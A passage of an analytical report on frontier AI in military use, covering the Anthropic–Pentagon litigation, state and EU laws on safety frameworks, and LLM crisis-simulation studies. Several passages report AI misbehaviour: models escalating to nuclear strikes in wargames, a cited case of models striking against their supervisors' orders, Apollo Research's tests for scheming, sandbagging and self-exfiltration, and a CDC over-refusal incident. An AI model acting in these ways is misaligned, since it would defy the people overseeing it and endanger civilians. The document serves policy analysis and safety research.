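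They also emphasised different facts about Claude. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the department's usage policy, while the Washington majority described the company as "willing and able" to enforce its contract through training. Both can be true, since Anthropic cannot change a model that the department already has but could train the next one to refuse more. The most plausible version of the department's concern is that Anthropic could do this and the department's tests might not reveal every new refusal, although nobody has shown that Anthropic planned to add any.

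### Where the litigation stands

The Washington ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, and the California ruling went against the broader bans that Trump and Hegseth announced. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal the California ruling.

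On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is a small basis for a forecast.

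### Which document contained the two refusals

Both refusals were in the usage policy that governed the department's access to Claude. The district court found that this policy had always contained them and described it as a "purely contractual limit". Trump and Hegseth also attacked Anthropic's "Terms of Service", and Michael's memo objected to terms that went beyond the law. None of them claimed the company's safety framework was the obstacle.

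Anthropic's policy for the department was looser than its published exceptions for governments. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. RedState reports that it also allowed weapons development, which the published exceptions exclude and Lin's order does not mention. If that is accurate, Anthropic let the department use Claude to help design weapons but not to operate them without human control.

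The Responsible Scaling Policy contains neither refusal, and both applied independently of it. The policy had no threshold for surveillance or autonomous weapons in version 2.2, which was in force until the day of the ultimatum, or in version 3.0.

The confusion is understandable, because Amodei defended the refusals by citing tests of what Claude could do reliably, and safety frameworks also base decisions on tests. But Anthropic had never turned that argument into a capability threshold, so there was no published test that Claude could pass to make autonomous weapons acceptable.

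### The timing of version 3.0

On the day Hegseth gave his ultimatum, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back unsafe models. This looked to some like a concession to the department, particularly because Anthropic had been under pressure over its usage policy for months.

The ultimatum itself is very unlikely to have caused the rewrite. Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the policy, which would have been difficult on the day of a meeting with Hegseth. The first Risk Report, also from February, would have taken time to prepare.

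Anthropic explained its rewrite of the policy with the collective-action argument described earlier, which does not involve the military. The company was also struggling to rule out that its models had reached one of the old thresholds, which gave it a motive to change the policy regardless of any sales to the department.

The content of the rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0, is the best evidence against a deal. The department wanted permission to use Claude for every lawful purpose, which the new version did not give. Two days after publishing it, Anthropic publicly refused the department's demand. Lin's account of the undisputed facts follows the negotiations closely but does not mention the policy.

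An indirect connection is harder to rule out. The department first demanded "all lawful uses" in autumn 2025, so the dispute and the rewrite may have overlapped for months. Anthropic's executives might have become more sympathetic to the argument that one company's restraint achieves little after seeing competitors accept terms that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic could also have chosen the publication date with the dispute in mind. No direct evidence supports either possibility, and the timing is weak evidence because Anthropic already had other reasons to change the policy.

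### A developer's power to hold a limit

Anthropic never agreed to drop its two limits. But the department could turn to other suppliers, and several accepted some form of the clause it wanted. Anthropic's refusal therefore restricted what the department could do with Claude, but whether the department could use other companies' AI for the same purposes depended on its agreements with them.

Anthropic told the California court that if all the measures stood, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other business related to the department. It estimated that the measures would reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns about the designation. A smaller developer might have given in to the department before a court could intervene.

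While the department was still using Claude, Anthropic had little power to enforce the limits. The version of Claude Gov in use had a monitoring tool that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not block anything. If an analyst had used Claude to track Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a whistleblower or a journalist.

A developer that relies on the contract alone has to trust the department to follow it. A restriction trained into the model is easier to enforce, because the model can refuse on a network that the developer cannot see. Under the Washington ruling, however, that kind of restriction also lets the department designate the developer a supply-chain risk, and the developer may then lose the business of the department and of every contractor who serves it.

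The same reasoning could apply to safeguards that a developer adopts under its safety framework. Suppose an army laboratory wants help with research on a dangerous virus, and the developer will not remove the classifier that blocks the laboratory's questions. The developer has good reasons to refuse, but the majority held that a developer's reasons do not matter. In the California case, the government repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Neither court decided whether a framework's safeguards can justify a designation, and the department would still have to show a risk to national security.

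Anthropic's greatest advantage was that parts of the government still wanted its models. According to press reports in the court record, in April, while the designation was in force, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss Mythos, and the NSA and NASA began using it. This kind of leverage comes from having an unusually capable model, and it lasts only until a competitor offers the government an equally capable one on looser terms.

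## What the law requires of frameworks and what it exempts

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on frontier safety frameworks or the risks those frameworks cover, but these laws leave out most military use. The US government has separate rules for its own military AI.

### California's Senate Bill 53

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each company must write, publish and comply with a safety framework.

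The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects the framework must address, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, protection of model weights and risks from the developer's internal use. It does not set the thresholds or the strength of the safeguards. A developer could therefore comply with a weak framework, as long as it published and followed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes much the same complaint. The advocacy group credits the law with holding developers to their own commitments but considers transparency alone insufficient.

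The duty to comply is the biggest change from the voluntary system. California's attorney general can now sue a developer that breaks its framework, misleads the public about following it or fails to publish a required document. The penalty, which only the attorney general can seek, is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.5% of the $200 million ceiling on each of the Pentagon's prototype contracts, so the fine alone would not deter a developer that wanted a large government deal.

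Under SB 53, developers can still weaken their frameworks. They must review the frameworks every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, but they don't have to get a regulator's approval or announce the change beforehand. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back unsafe models.

Anthropic and OpenAI both address legal requirements in documents separate from their main frameworks. The duty to comply applies most clearly to the document a developer publishes to satisfy the law, so California might not be able to enforce a promise that appears only in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

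### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The law requires a framework to deal only with catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident in which more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or which does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

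- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

Much military AI falls outside this definition before any exemption applies. If a model recommends a building to strike and an officer checks and approves it, a person has overseen the decision. A campaign that kills thousands of people in separate small strikes may contain no single incident large enough to meet the definition. Mass surveillance falls outside it because surveillance doesn't directly kill anyone or destroy property.

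The law excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government". Legislators added this exemption by amending the bill before it passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The US Constitution gives states little power to regulate federal operations, so the exemption may partly restate an existing limit.

The exemption changes very little for ordinary air strikes, because lawful killing in war is not murder. It matters much more for weapons research and hacking. A federal laboratory that used a model to design a nuclear warhead would be getting expert-level help with a nuclear weapon, and an unsupervised hacking operation by the NSA would be a cyberattack. Without the exemption, a developer would have to consider the risks of both. Offensive hacking and research on weapons of mass destruction are also the military uses that developers' own thresholds come closest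 to covering, so the exemption applies where a framework would have contributed most.

The exemption covers only lawful activity, but the statute does not specify whose law applies or who decides. An American operation against a foreign power grid could be legal under US law but a crime in the target country. A developer would probably have to rely on the government's legal opinion, as it does under an any-lawful-use clause.

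The exemption also covers only the federal government, not state police forces or foreign armies. An unsupervised attack by an allied cyber command could therefore count as a catastrophic risk even if the same attack by the NSA did not. The exemption probably does not cover what criminals do with a model stolen from an agency, either. If they used it to attack hospitals, as other attackers did with the NSA's EternalBlue exploit, a developer could hardly call that lawful federal activity.

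### How SB 53 applies to models made for US agencies

The exemption removes certain risks, but no models, from a framework's required scope. A developer's framework must cover its frontier models, including those it sells only to governments. If an intelligence agency uses a model, the developer must still consider risks such as theft and loss of control.

SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, and it defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party for use. An intelligence agency is a third party, so Claude Gov is deployed under California law, even though Anthropic's policy leaves open whether it is "publicly deployed". Whether Claude Gov needs its own report depends on whether the retraining was a substantial modification, and the law lets developers explain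 in their frameworks how they decide that.

The report must describe the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact material to protect national security, but it must then keep the full text for five years and, as far as secrecy allows, describe the redaction and give the reason for it.

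The act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. It does not define a strict conflict, but the natural reading is that the developer cannot obey both the act and the contract.

The contract for the analysts' model described earlier bars Anthropic from revealing the model's purpose. SB 53 requires Anthropic to state the intended uses but allows redactions for national security, so Anthropic could probably comply with both the contract and the law. An any-lawful-use clause would not usually conflict with SB 53 either, since it does not prevent a developer from assessing a model or publishing a report.

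A contract that required the developer to switch off a safeguard would be different. If a framework promised a biological-weapons classifier on every deployment and a federal laboratory's contract required a version without one, the developer could follow the contract and break its published promise without penalty under SB 53. If the contract were secret, the public might never learn that the promise no longer applied to that deployment. Anthropic would seldom need SB 53's protection, because its framework already allows exemptions for trusted users.

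A developer may not stop employees who work on these risks from reporting its violations of the act to the attorney general or a federal authority, or punish them for doing so. This protection does not override federal secrecy law, so an employee who worked on a classified model would have to be careful about what to disclose and to whom.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois's governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Both states adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the exemption for lawful federal activity (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

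| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to have a framework | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Lawful federal activity | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

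The Illinois penalties come from a version of the bill that preceded the final one. Its provisions on enforcement and other laws included no clause on conflicts with federal contracts. Neither IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, nor Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* mentions such a clause in its summary of the New York law. Without one, a developer in the position of the laboratory's supplier might have to argue that federal law overrides state law.

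Illinois's audits are the most important difference for government models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check that it has met its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor can see unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may insist on precautions such as a ban on taking notes. An auditor could therefore check what a developer had removed from a report on a government model, unless the passage was classified and the auditor lacked clearance. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the audit report.

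### The EU AI Act's military exclusion

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as chatbots and targeting tools, and for general-purpose models, such as Claude, which companies use to build many different systems.

Article 2(3), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, excludes AI systems that companies sell or people use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether the user is an army or a private company. Another paragraph excludes systems that are not on the EU market if people in the EU use their output only for these purposes. For example, an American system in Virginia that sent target lists to a US base in Germany would fall outside the act.

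artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* justifies the exclusion partly on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to member states, and partly on the grounds that defence policy is subject to public international law. Under the same recital, the provider of a system sold for both military and civilian use has to comply with the act, but the act does not restrict how an army then uses the system. If a company sells the same assistant to hospitals and the French defence ministry, it has to meet the act's requirements, while the ministry remains free to use the assistant to plan strikes.

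Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, argues that the act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. He is right about their military use, but the recital specifies what the provider of such a system must do. Another problem, raised on Verfassungsblog, is that national security is hard to distinguish from public security. An intelligence service and a police force may search the same phone records with the same software, yet only the intelligence service would clearly qualify for the exclusion.

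Article 2(1), as reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 2*, covers providers of both systems and general-purpose models, but the military exclusion mentions only systems. A developer that sells a general-purpose model in Europe therefore keeps its duties for that model even if defence ministries also buy it.

The law is less clear about a model that a developer trains solely for a defence ministry. Read literally, the exclusion does not cover such a model. But the developer would normally deliver it as part of a system, and the treaties leave national security to member states, so a court might well extend the exclusion to the model.

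### What the Code of Practice asks for

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks to things such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show they have done so. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show compliance another way.

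A developer that signs the chapter on safety and security must write a framework that defines risk tiers, explains how it decides whether a risk is acceptable and describes the safeguards for each tier. It sends this framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Before putting a model on the market, it also sends the office a report on that model, which it may redact only where national-security law requires this.

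Every signatory must assess the four risk areas that OpenAI uses in its Frontier Governance Framework. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, so a developer could decide to assess its model's usefulness for mass surveillance. The developer has little legal reason to assess the model's usefulness for targeting, because the act does not cover military operations and mainly addresses effects inside the EU.

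The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that could mean $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The EU can therefore fine a developer much more heavily, but it cannot use those fines to limit what an army does with the model.

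### The US government's rules on its own military AI

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers the weapons that developers' thresholds leave out. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Besides the rule on human judgement discussed earlier, it requires the Pentagon to test these weapons under realistic conditions. The weapons should also stop or get further instructions if they cannot finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended.

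Most autonomous weapons that use lethal force need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. One of the three who decide on development is the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Emil Michael held when he negotiated with Anthropic. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks.

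The directive is an internal order that binds suppliers only through their contracts, according to *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a guide by the compliance company Modulos. The directive does not apply to cyber operations, which most frontier safety frameworks do address. It also contains little about language models that recommend targets to officers, because these models give advice and are not themselves weapons.

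The Biden administration's national-security AI framework of October 2024 filled some of these gaps. It accompanied a presidential memorandum and applied to the military and the intelligence agencies. Among other things, it prohibited agencies from using AI to:

- track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff
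- remove human control over actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons

For other high-impact uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system and monitor it, although their chief AI officers could grant waivers. Because the framework regulated what officials did with a system, it could cover surveillance, targeting support and nuclear command without a capability test.

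The 2024 framework's status became uncertain within three months, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025 and ordered a review of the policies that followed from that order. Hegseth's January 2026 memo then pushed the Pentagon in the opposite direction from the framework. Agency lawyers might still treat parts of it as good practice, but outsiders have little basis for relying on it.

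Congress has mostly imposed reporting requirements. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the department to tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The act for 2025 requires yearly reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the United States approves and deploys. It also states as policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these provisions prohibits an autonomous weapon. In spring 2026, Axios described Congress as stalled on military AI.

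The government is mainly responsible for checking its own compliance with these rules. The department's officials review its weapons, its lawyers assess whether those weapons are legal, and its inspector general can investigate. Congressional committees see some of the results. These people have access to classified operations, which developers and state attorneys general usually lack, but most of them work for the department they are judging.

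### Sixty deaths in a lawful operation

Suppose a frontier model contributes to a lawful military operation in which 60 people die in a single incident. This exceeds the threshold in the three state laws, but whether the deaths count depends on what the model did and for whom. The table gives the most likely reading of each set of rules. The EU column is for a system that the military uses only for military operations.

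| What happened | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model recommended a target, and a US officer checked and approved it | Not counted: a person oversaw the decision, and federal activity is exempt | Excluded | Probably does not apply, because the model only gave advice |
| US drones chose their own targets within limits that an officer had set | Not counted: lawful killing is not murder, and federal activity is exempt | Excluded | Applies, and requires testing and usually senior approval |
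| A US agency's model attacked a power grid without supervision, and hospital patients died | Not counted, but only because federal activity is exempt | Excluded | Does not apply to cyber operations |
| An allied army's model did the same | Probably counted | Excluded | Does not apply to other countries |

The table shows that the number of deaths has little effect on which rules apply. The model has the same ability and does the same harm in both power-grid cases, but the state laws require a developer to plan for only one of them. Whether Directive 3000.09 applies depends on the type of weapon and how much control people have over it, not on a minimum number of deaths.

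The exemption for federal activity would not apply if the operation were unlawful. Even then, the first case would not count under the state laws, because an officer approved the strike. The second case might count if a human who did what the drones did would be guilty of murder and the limits the officer set did not amount to meaningful oversight.

The state laws could also apply to a lawful operation if a model gets out of control. Developers have to report any incident in which losing control of a frontier model causes death or injury. The rule has no minimum number of victims and no exemption for federal activity. If one of the drones ignored an order to return and killed one person, the developer of the model that controlled it would probably have to report the death. In California, however, the reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, and a developer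 that cannot see how the military uses its model might never discover it.

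## Whether military uses could be given thresholds

Neither the developers' frameworks nor the laws that cover them set a threshold for targeting or nuclear command. A threshold needs something to measure, and OpenAI, for example, tracks only dangers it can test for. Researchers have begun to look for suitable measures, mostly by having language models play national leaders in simulated crises and recording how often they escalate.

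### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this kind. In each simulation, one model played eight fictional nations for 14 days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models from 2023 in three starting scenarios (neutral, after an invasion and after a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

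They sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave level x a score of 2^x − 4, so de-escalation scores −2, posturing 4, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over the 14 days. In the neutral scenario, the average score for GPT-3.5 rose from 10.15 to 26.02.

Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat in the neutral scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched any. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7% of its actions. In some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single day, with no reliable pattern, and Rivera and colleagues concluded that limits on deployment would be hard to formulate.

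In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games against each other as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War rivals. Each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

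In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation's random accidents escalated its less extreme choices.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios themselves. Even so, a developer that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have called it restrained.

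The game's rules help explain the 95%. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. In some scenarios, the aggressor was also told that the opportunity might not come again. Escalation was therefore often a good strategy, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models. The result shows that these models will use nuclear weapons to win a game that rewards it, but not how often they would recommend a strike to a real government.

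*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the newest and largest experiment, used multiple-choice questions instead of a game. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. About half concerned escalation, and the others covered arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers put different real countries in the decision-maker's role and asked every question five times with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers.

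Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, compared with 10% for the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real differences in the countries' nuclear doctrines.

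The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. But the most consistent model on escalation, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also chose nuclear use most often.

In the two experiments from 2026, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games but chose nuclear use in under 2% of its multiple-choice answers. Part of the gap arises because Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average and a strike in any turn counts. A model with an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of such games. The rules and the opponent probably account for much of the rest. A threshold of "under 2%" would therefore mean little unless it specified the type of test and whether the figure applied to each decision or to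 a whole crisis.

Some researchers have tested tasks closer to an army's daily work. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured how often models in a simulated conflict attacked civilian targets, how often they attacked targets with both civilian and military uses, and how many civilian casualties they accepted. Every model broke the law of armed conflict by attacking some civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine models on 136 tactical scenarios from wars since 1945. Closed commercial models consistently outperformed those with downloadable weights, so an army that runs its own copy of an open model may get worse advice.

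### What simulated play says about real use

These experiments weaken the argument that nobody can measure the omitted risks. They produce numbers that differ between models and can be checked by another team. They also reveal failures that a developer could test for before release, such as advice that changes when a question is repeated.

The experiments provide much less evidence about what would happen in a real crisis. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model would most likely write assessments and options for officials. None of the three nuclear experiments measured how officials respond to such advice. They also used commercial models with general instructions, while a military would add its own documents and tools and might use a version that refuses fewer requests.

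Evaluators also have no correct answers to compare a model's answers with. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to the same questions, partly because experts disagree so much. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) took a human baseline from four political simulations played at American universities, and gave six models the same briefings and options as the players. But people in a classroom exercise do not face the fear and responsibility of a head of government. According to the position paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), no existing method can verify whether an advanced model's decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation in military use.

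Nuclear command may not need a threshold of this kind. Compliance with a rule that no model may order a launch depends on how people build the command system, so inspectors could check it without knowing how often the model would choose war. Models' advice is harder to regulate with such a rule, since a government cannot easily ban every summary that might influence a president.

### The safety co-option critique

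Engineers who build reactors, aircraft and weapons have their own tradition of setting limits on risk. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that AI developers have displaced this tradition while borrowing its vocabulary. Khlaaf has also criticized OpenAI's Pentagon contract.

Khlaaf and West begin their argument with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr separated the size of a risk, which experts can estimate, from the amount of risk a society will accept, which its democratic institutions should decide. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Khlaaf and West object that AI developers now both estimate the risks and decide how much risk is acceptable, including how many deaths.

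Khlaaf and West also object to how developers use established terms. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. It has to show that the system meets an existing target. They criticise Google DeepMind's framework for using safety cases to produce the targets themselves. Such language could mislead a military official into thinking that a model has passed the tests required of a weapon.

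For a military AI system, the older standards would require roughly the following steps:

1. The buyer defines the application and the conditions in which people will use the system.
2. Accountable institutions decide how much risk is acceptable there.
3. Engineers analyse the hazards, tracing how each fault could cause harm, including faults in connected systems.
4. They set a maximum failure rate for each safety function.
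5. Testers check that the system meets its specification and works in realistic conditions, and they continue testing after the army starts using it.

Engineers often express a safety function's failure rate as a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. A level 1 function may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and a level 4 function 0.001% to 0.01%. If a function meant to stop a system from proposing hospitals as targets were needed 10,000 times during a war, it would fail between 100 and 1,000 times at level 1, and at most about once at level 4.

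General benchmarks cannot supply this evidence, because a model's score on puzzles or biology questions is a very poor guide to how well it identifies targets. Similarly, aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no test for vehicles in general.

The third step matters because errors accumulate. Khlaaf and West cite reports that Israeli forces in Gaza used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, although such models are known to be less accurate in Arabic. The results could then feed into other systems that recommend targets. Another algorithm used mobile-phone signals to estimate how many civilians were in an area, without allowing for phones that were switched off or children who had none. If a message passed through three stages that were each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, the final result would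 be right only about 86% of the time.

Developers can reply that these standards cannot help them decide whether to release a general model, as their frameworks do, because the decision comes before anyone knows all the model's applications and because nobody can calculate a failure rate for a pandemic that has never happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds found in aviation and nuclear power, but it also calls frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that organisations currently use. Khlaaf and West dismiss many of the risks that frameworks cover as speculative. That view is harder to defend for cyberattacks since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

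The displacement claim is also only partly convincing. Khlaaf and West cite Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that was supposed to work out how to evaluate generative AI and chose broad capability tests over traditional methods. But the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons still requires realistic testing. The critique is most persuasive for systems that only give advice, which the directive probably does not cover.

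On balance, the critique is a good argument against treating a framework as proof that a model is fit for combat, but a weaker one against having frameworks at all. A developer can use a capability threshold to decide whether to release a model, and an army can still apply its own standard before using that model to choose targets.

### Apollo Research's tests and limits on access

Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) attempts to add tests for misalignment to the military's own procedures. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own. The paper's guidelines use two principles from existing assurance rules, reliability and governability. A model is reliable if it dependably does its job without undesirable behaviour, and governable if people can disengage or deactivate it when it behaves in unintended ways.

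Apollo wants agencies to test whether a model would undermine oversight, copy itself out of its environment, deliberately underperform, sabotage work, leak information, cheat on its tasks, gain extra access or lie. Separate control evaluations would help agencies judge whether they could control such a model. Agencies would run the tests in controlled environments at first, then repeat them with nearly real data, moving from unclassified work to more sensitive settings. They would write down acceptable failure rates before testing and use them afterwards to decide whether to deploy the model.

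The governability tests address a plausible danger. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* cites simulations from 2025 in which models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Setting the acceptable failure rates in advance also meets one of Khlaaf and West's demands, because an agency could not quietly lower its standard after a disappointing result.

But a model could pass all these tests and still be dangerous. It might obey every order and answer honestly, but propose the wrong building as a target because the footage was blurred. It might also help with an unlawful operation without secretly reporting it, since Apollo counts secret whistleblowing as a failure. The tests would also have to specify which trained refusals an agency accepts. Otherwise, an agency that defines the model's job broadly enough could count a refusal to track protesters as unreliable behaviour.

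*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes limiting who may obtain a capability. It argues that existing frameworks specify what developers must do as models improve but say little about who may use the resulting capabilities, and that the same thresholds and tests could be used to assign access tiers. OpenAI's trusted-access programmes already work somewhat like this.

For governments, the difficulty is deciding who belongs in the top tier. Restricting a powerful hacking model to states would keep it from criminals but also give those states an advantage over everyone else, including their own citizens. A rule meant to prevent the concentration of power would have to limit what members of the top tier may do as well as who may join it.

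### A threshold for targeting support

Targeting support is a useful test case because researchers can already measure part of the danger. The example below is a possible threshold for the system described earlier, which reviews drone footage and proposes buildings to strike. The 1% limit is only an illustration, and a real figure would need a public decision.

| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
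| Use covered | A model proposes or ranks targets, and an officer decides |
| Quantity measured | The share of proposed targets that are civilian objects, in past cases that investigators have since resolved |
| Limit | Below 1%, with 95% confidence, for each type of terrain and sensor |
| Safeguard if the system does not meet the limit | The model may describe footage but may not propose or rank targets |
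| Who can halt use | The commander, or a test official who does not report to that command |

This threshold triggers safeguards when the model is not accurate enough, whereas a framework's thresholds trigger them when a model becomes too capable. The quantity it uses is similar to Drinkall's measure of attacks on civilian targets. The last row omits the developer because the developer could not switch off a model on a classified network, though it could refuse to supply the next version until the system met the limit.

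The limit determines how many cases the testers need. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 299 independent cases would be 0.99^299, or just under 5%. A system that made no errors in 299 cases would therefore just meet the limit, and one that made a few would need a larger test. A limit of 0.1% would require about 3,000 cases without an error, and a limit of 0.01%, the upper end of integrity level 4, would require about 30,000. An army might be able to collect 300 resolved cases for one type of terrain, but probably not 30,000.

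The rule depends on knowing what each building really was, and after a strike there may be no surviving witnesses. The army's own records may repeat the intelligence that led to the strike, so a mistaken target would appear in them as a correct one. Investigators are also more likely to examine strikes that journalists or relatives have complained about, which would make the sample unrepresentative. Even with perfect information, lawyers may disagree about some cases, such as whether an army may attack a bridge that carries both ambulances and tanks.

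Because the footage is classified, the developer usually cannot see it and the army cannot publish it. The developer could test the model on public or simulated images, but a good result would not show that the model works with the army's sensors. The army would therefore have to run the decisive test itself, on a system that its own commanders want to use. Officials with security clearance from outside the command could check the result, but the public would have to trust them.

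Test results may no longer apply when conditions change. An enemy who knows what the system looks for will hide it, or will make civilian buildings look like military ones. A result from last year's war in open country may be worthless in a city. The rule partly addresses this by requiring separate tests for each type of terrain, but somebody still has to notice when conditions have changed and order a new test.

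The limit also does not cap the number of deaths. At an error rate of 1%, a list of two hundred buildings would include two civilian ones on average, and fifty such lists would include a hundred. Officers would catch some of these mistakes if they had time to check each building. A better rule would measure the errors that remain after officers review the list and limit how many targets each officer may approve in an hour.

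Despite these problems, the threshold can identify bad systems. A system that proposed civilian buildings in 20% of resolved cases would clearly fail, even if investigators had mislabelled a few cases. Passing the threshold is much weaker evidence that a system is safe enough to use.

### Who should set the limits

Developers could extend their frameworks to military uses. They already test models before any army has them, and most of the experiments described above used commercial models and unclassified scenarios. A developer could repeat some of these experiments for each release and publish the results. Officials who rely on a model's advice would benefit from knowing how often that advice changes between runs.

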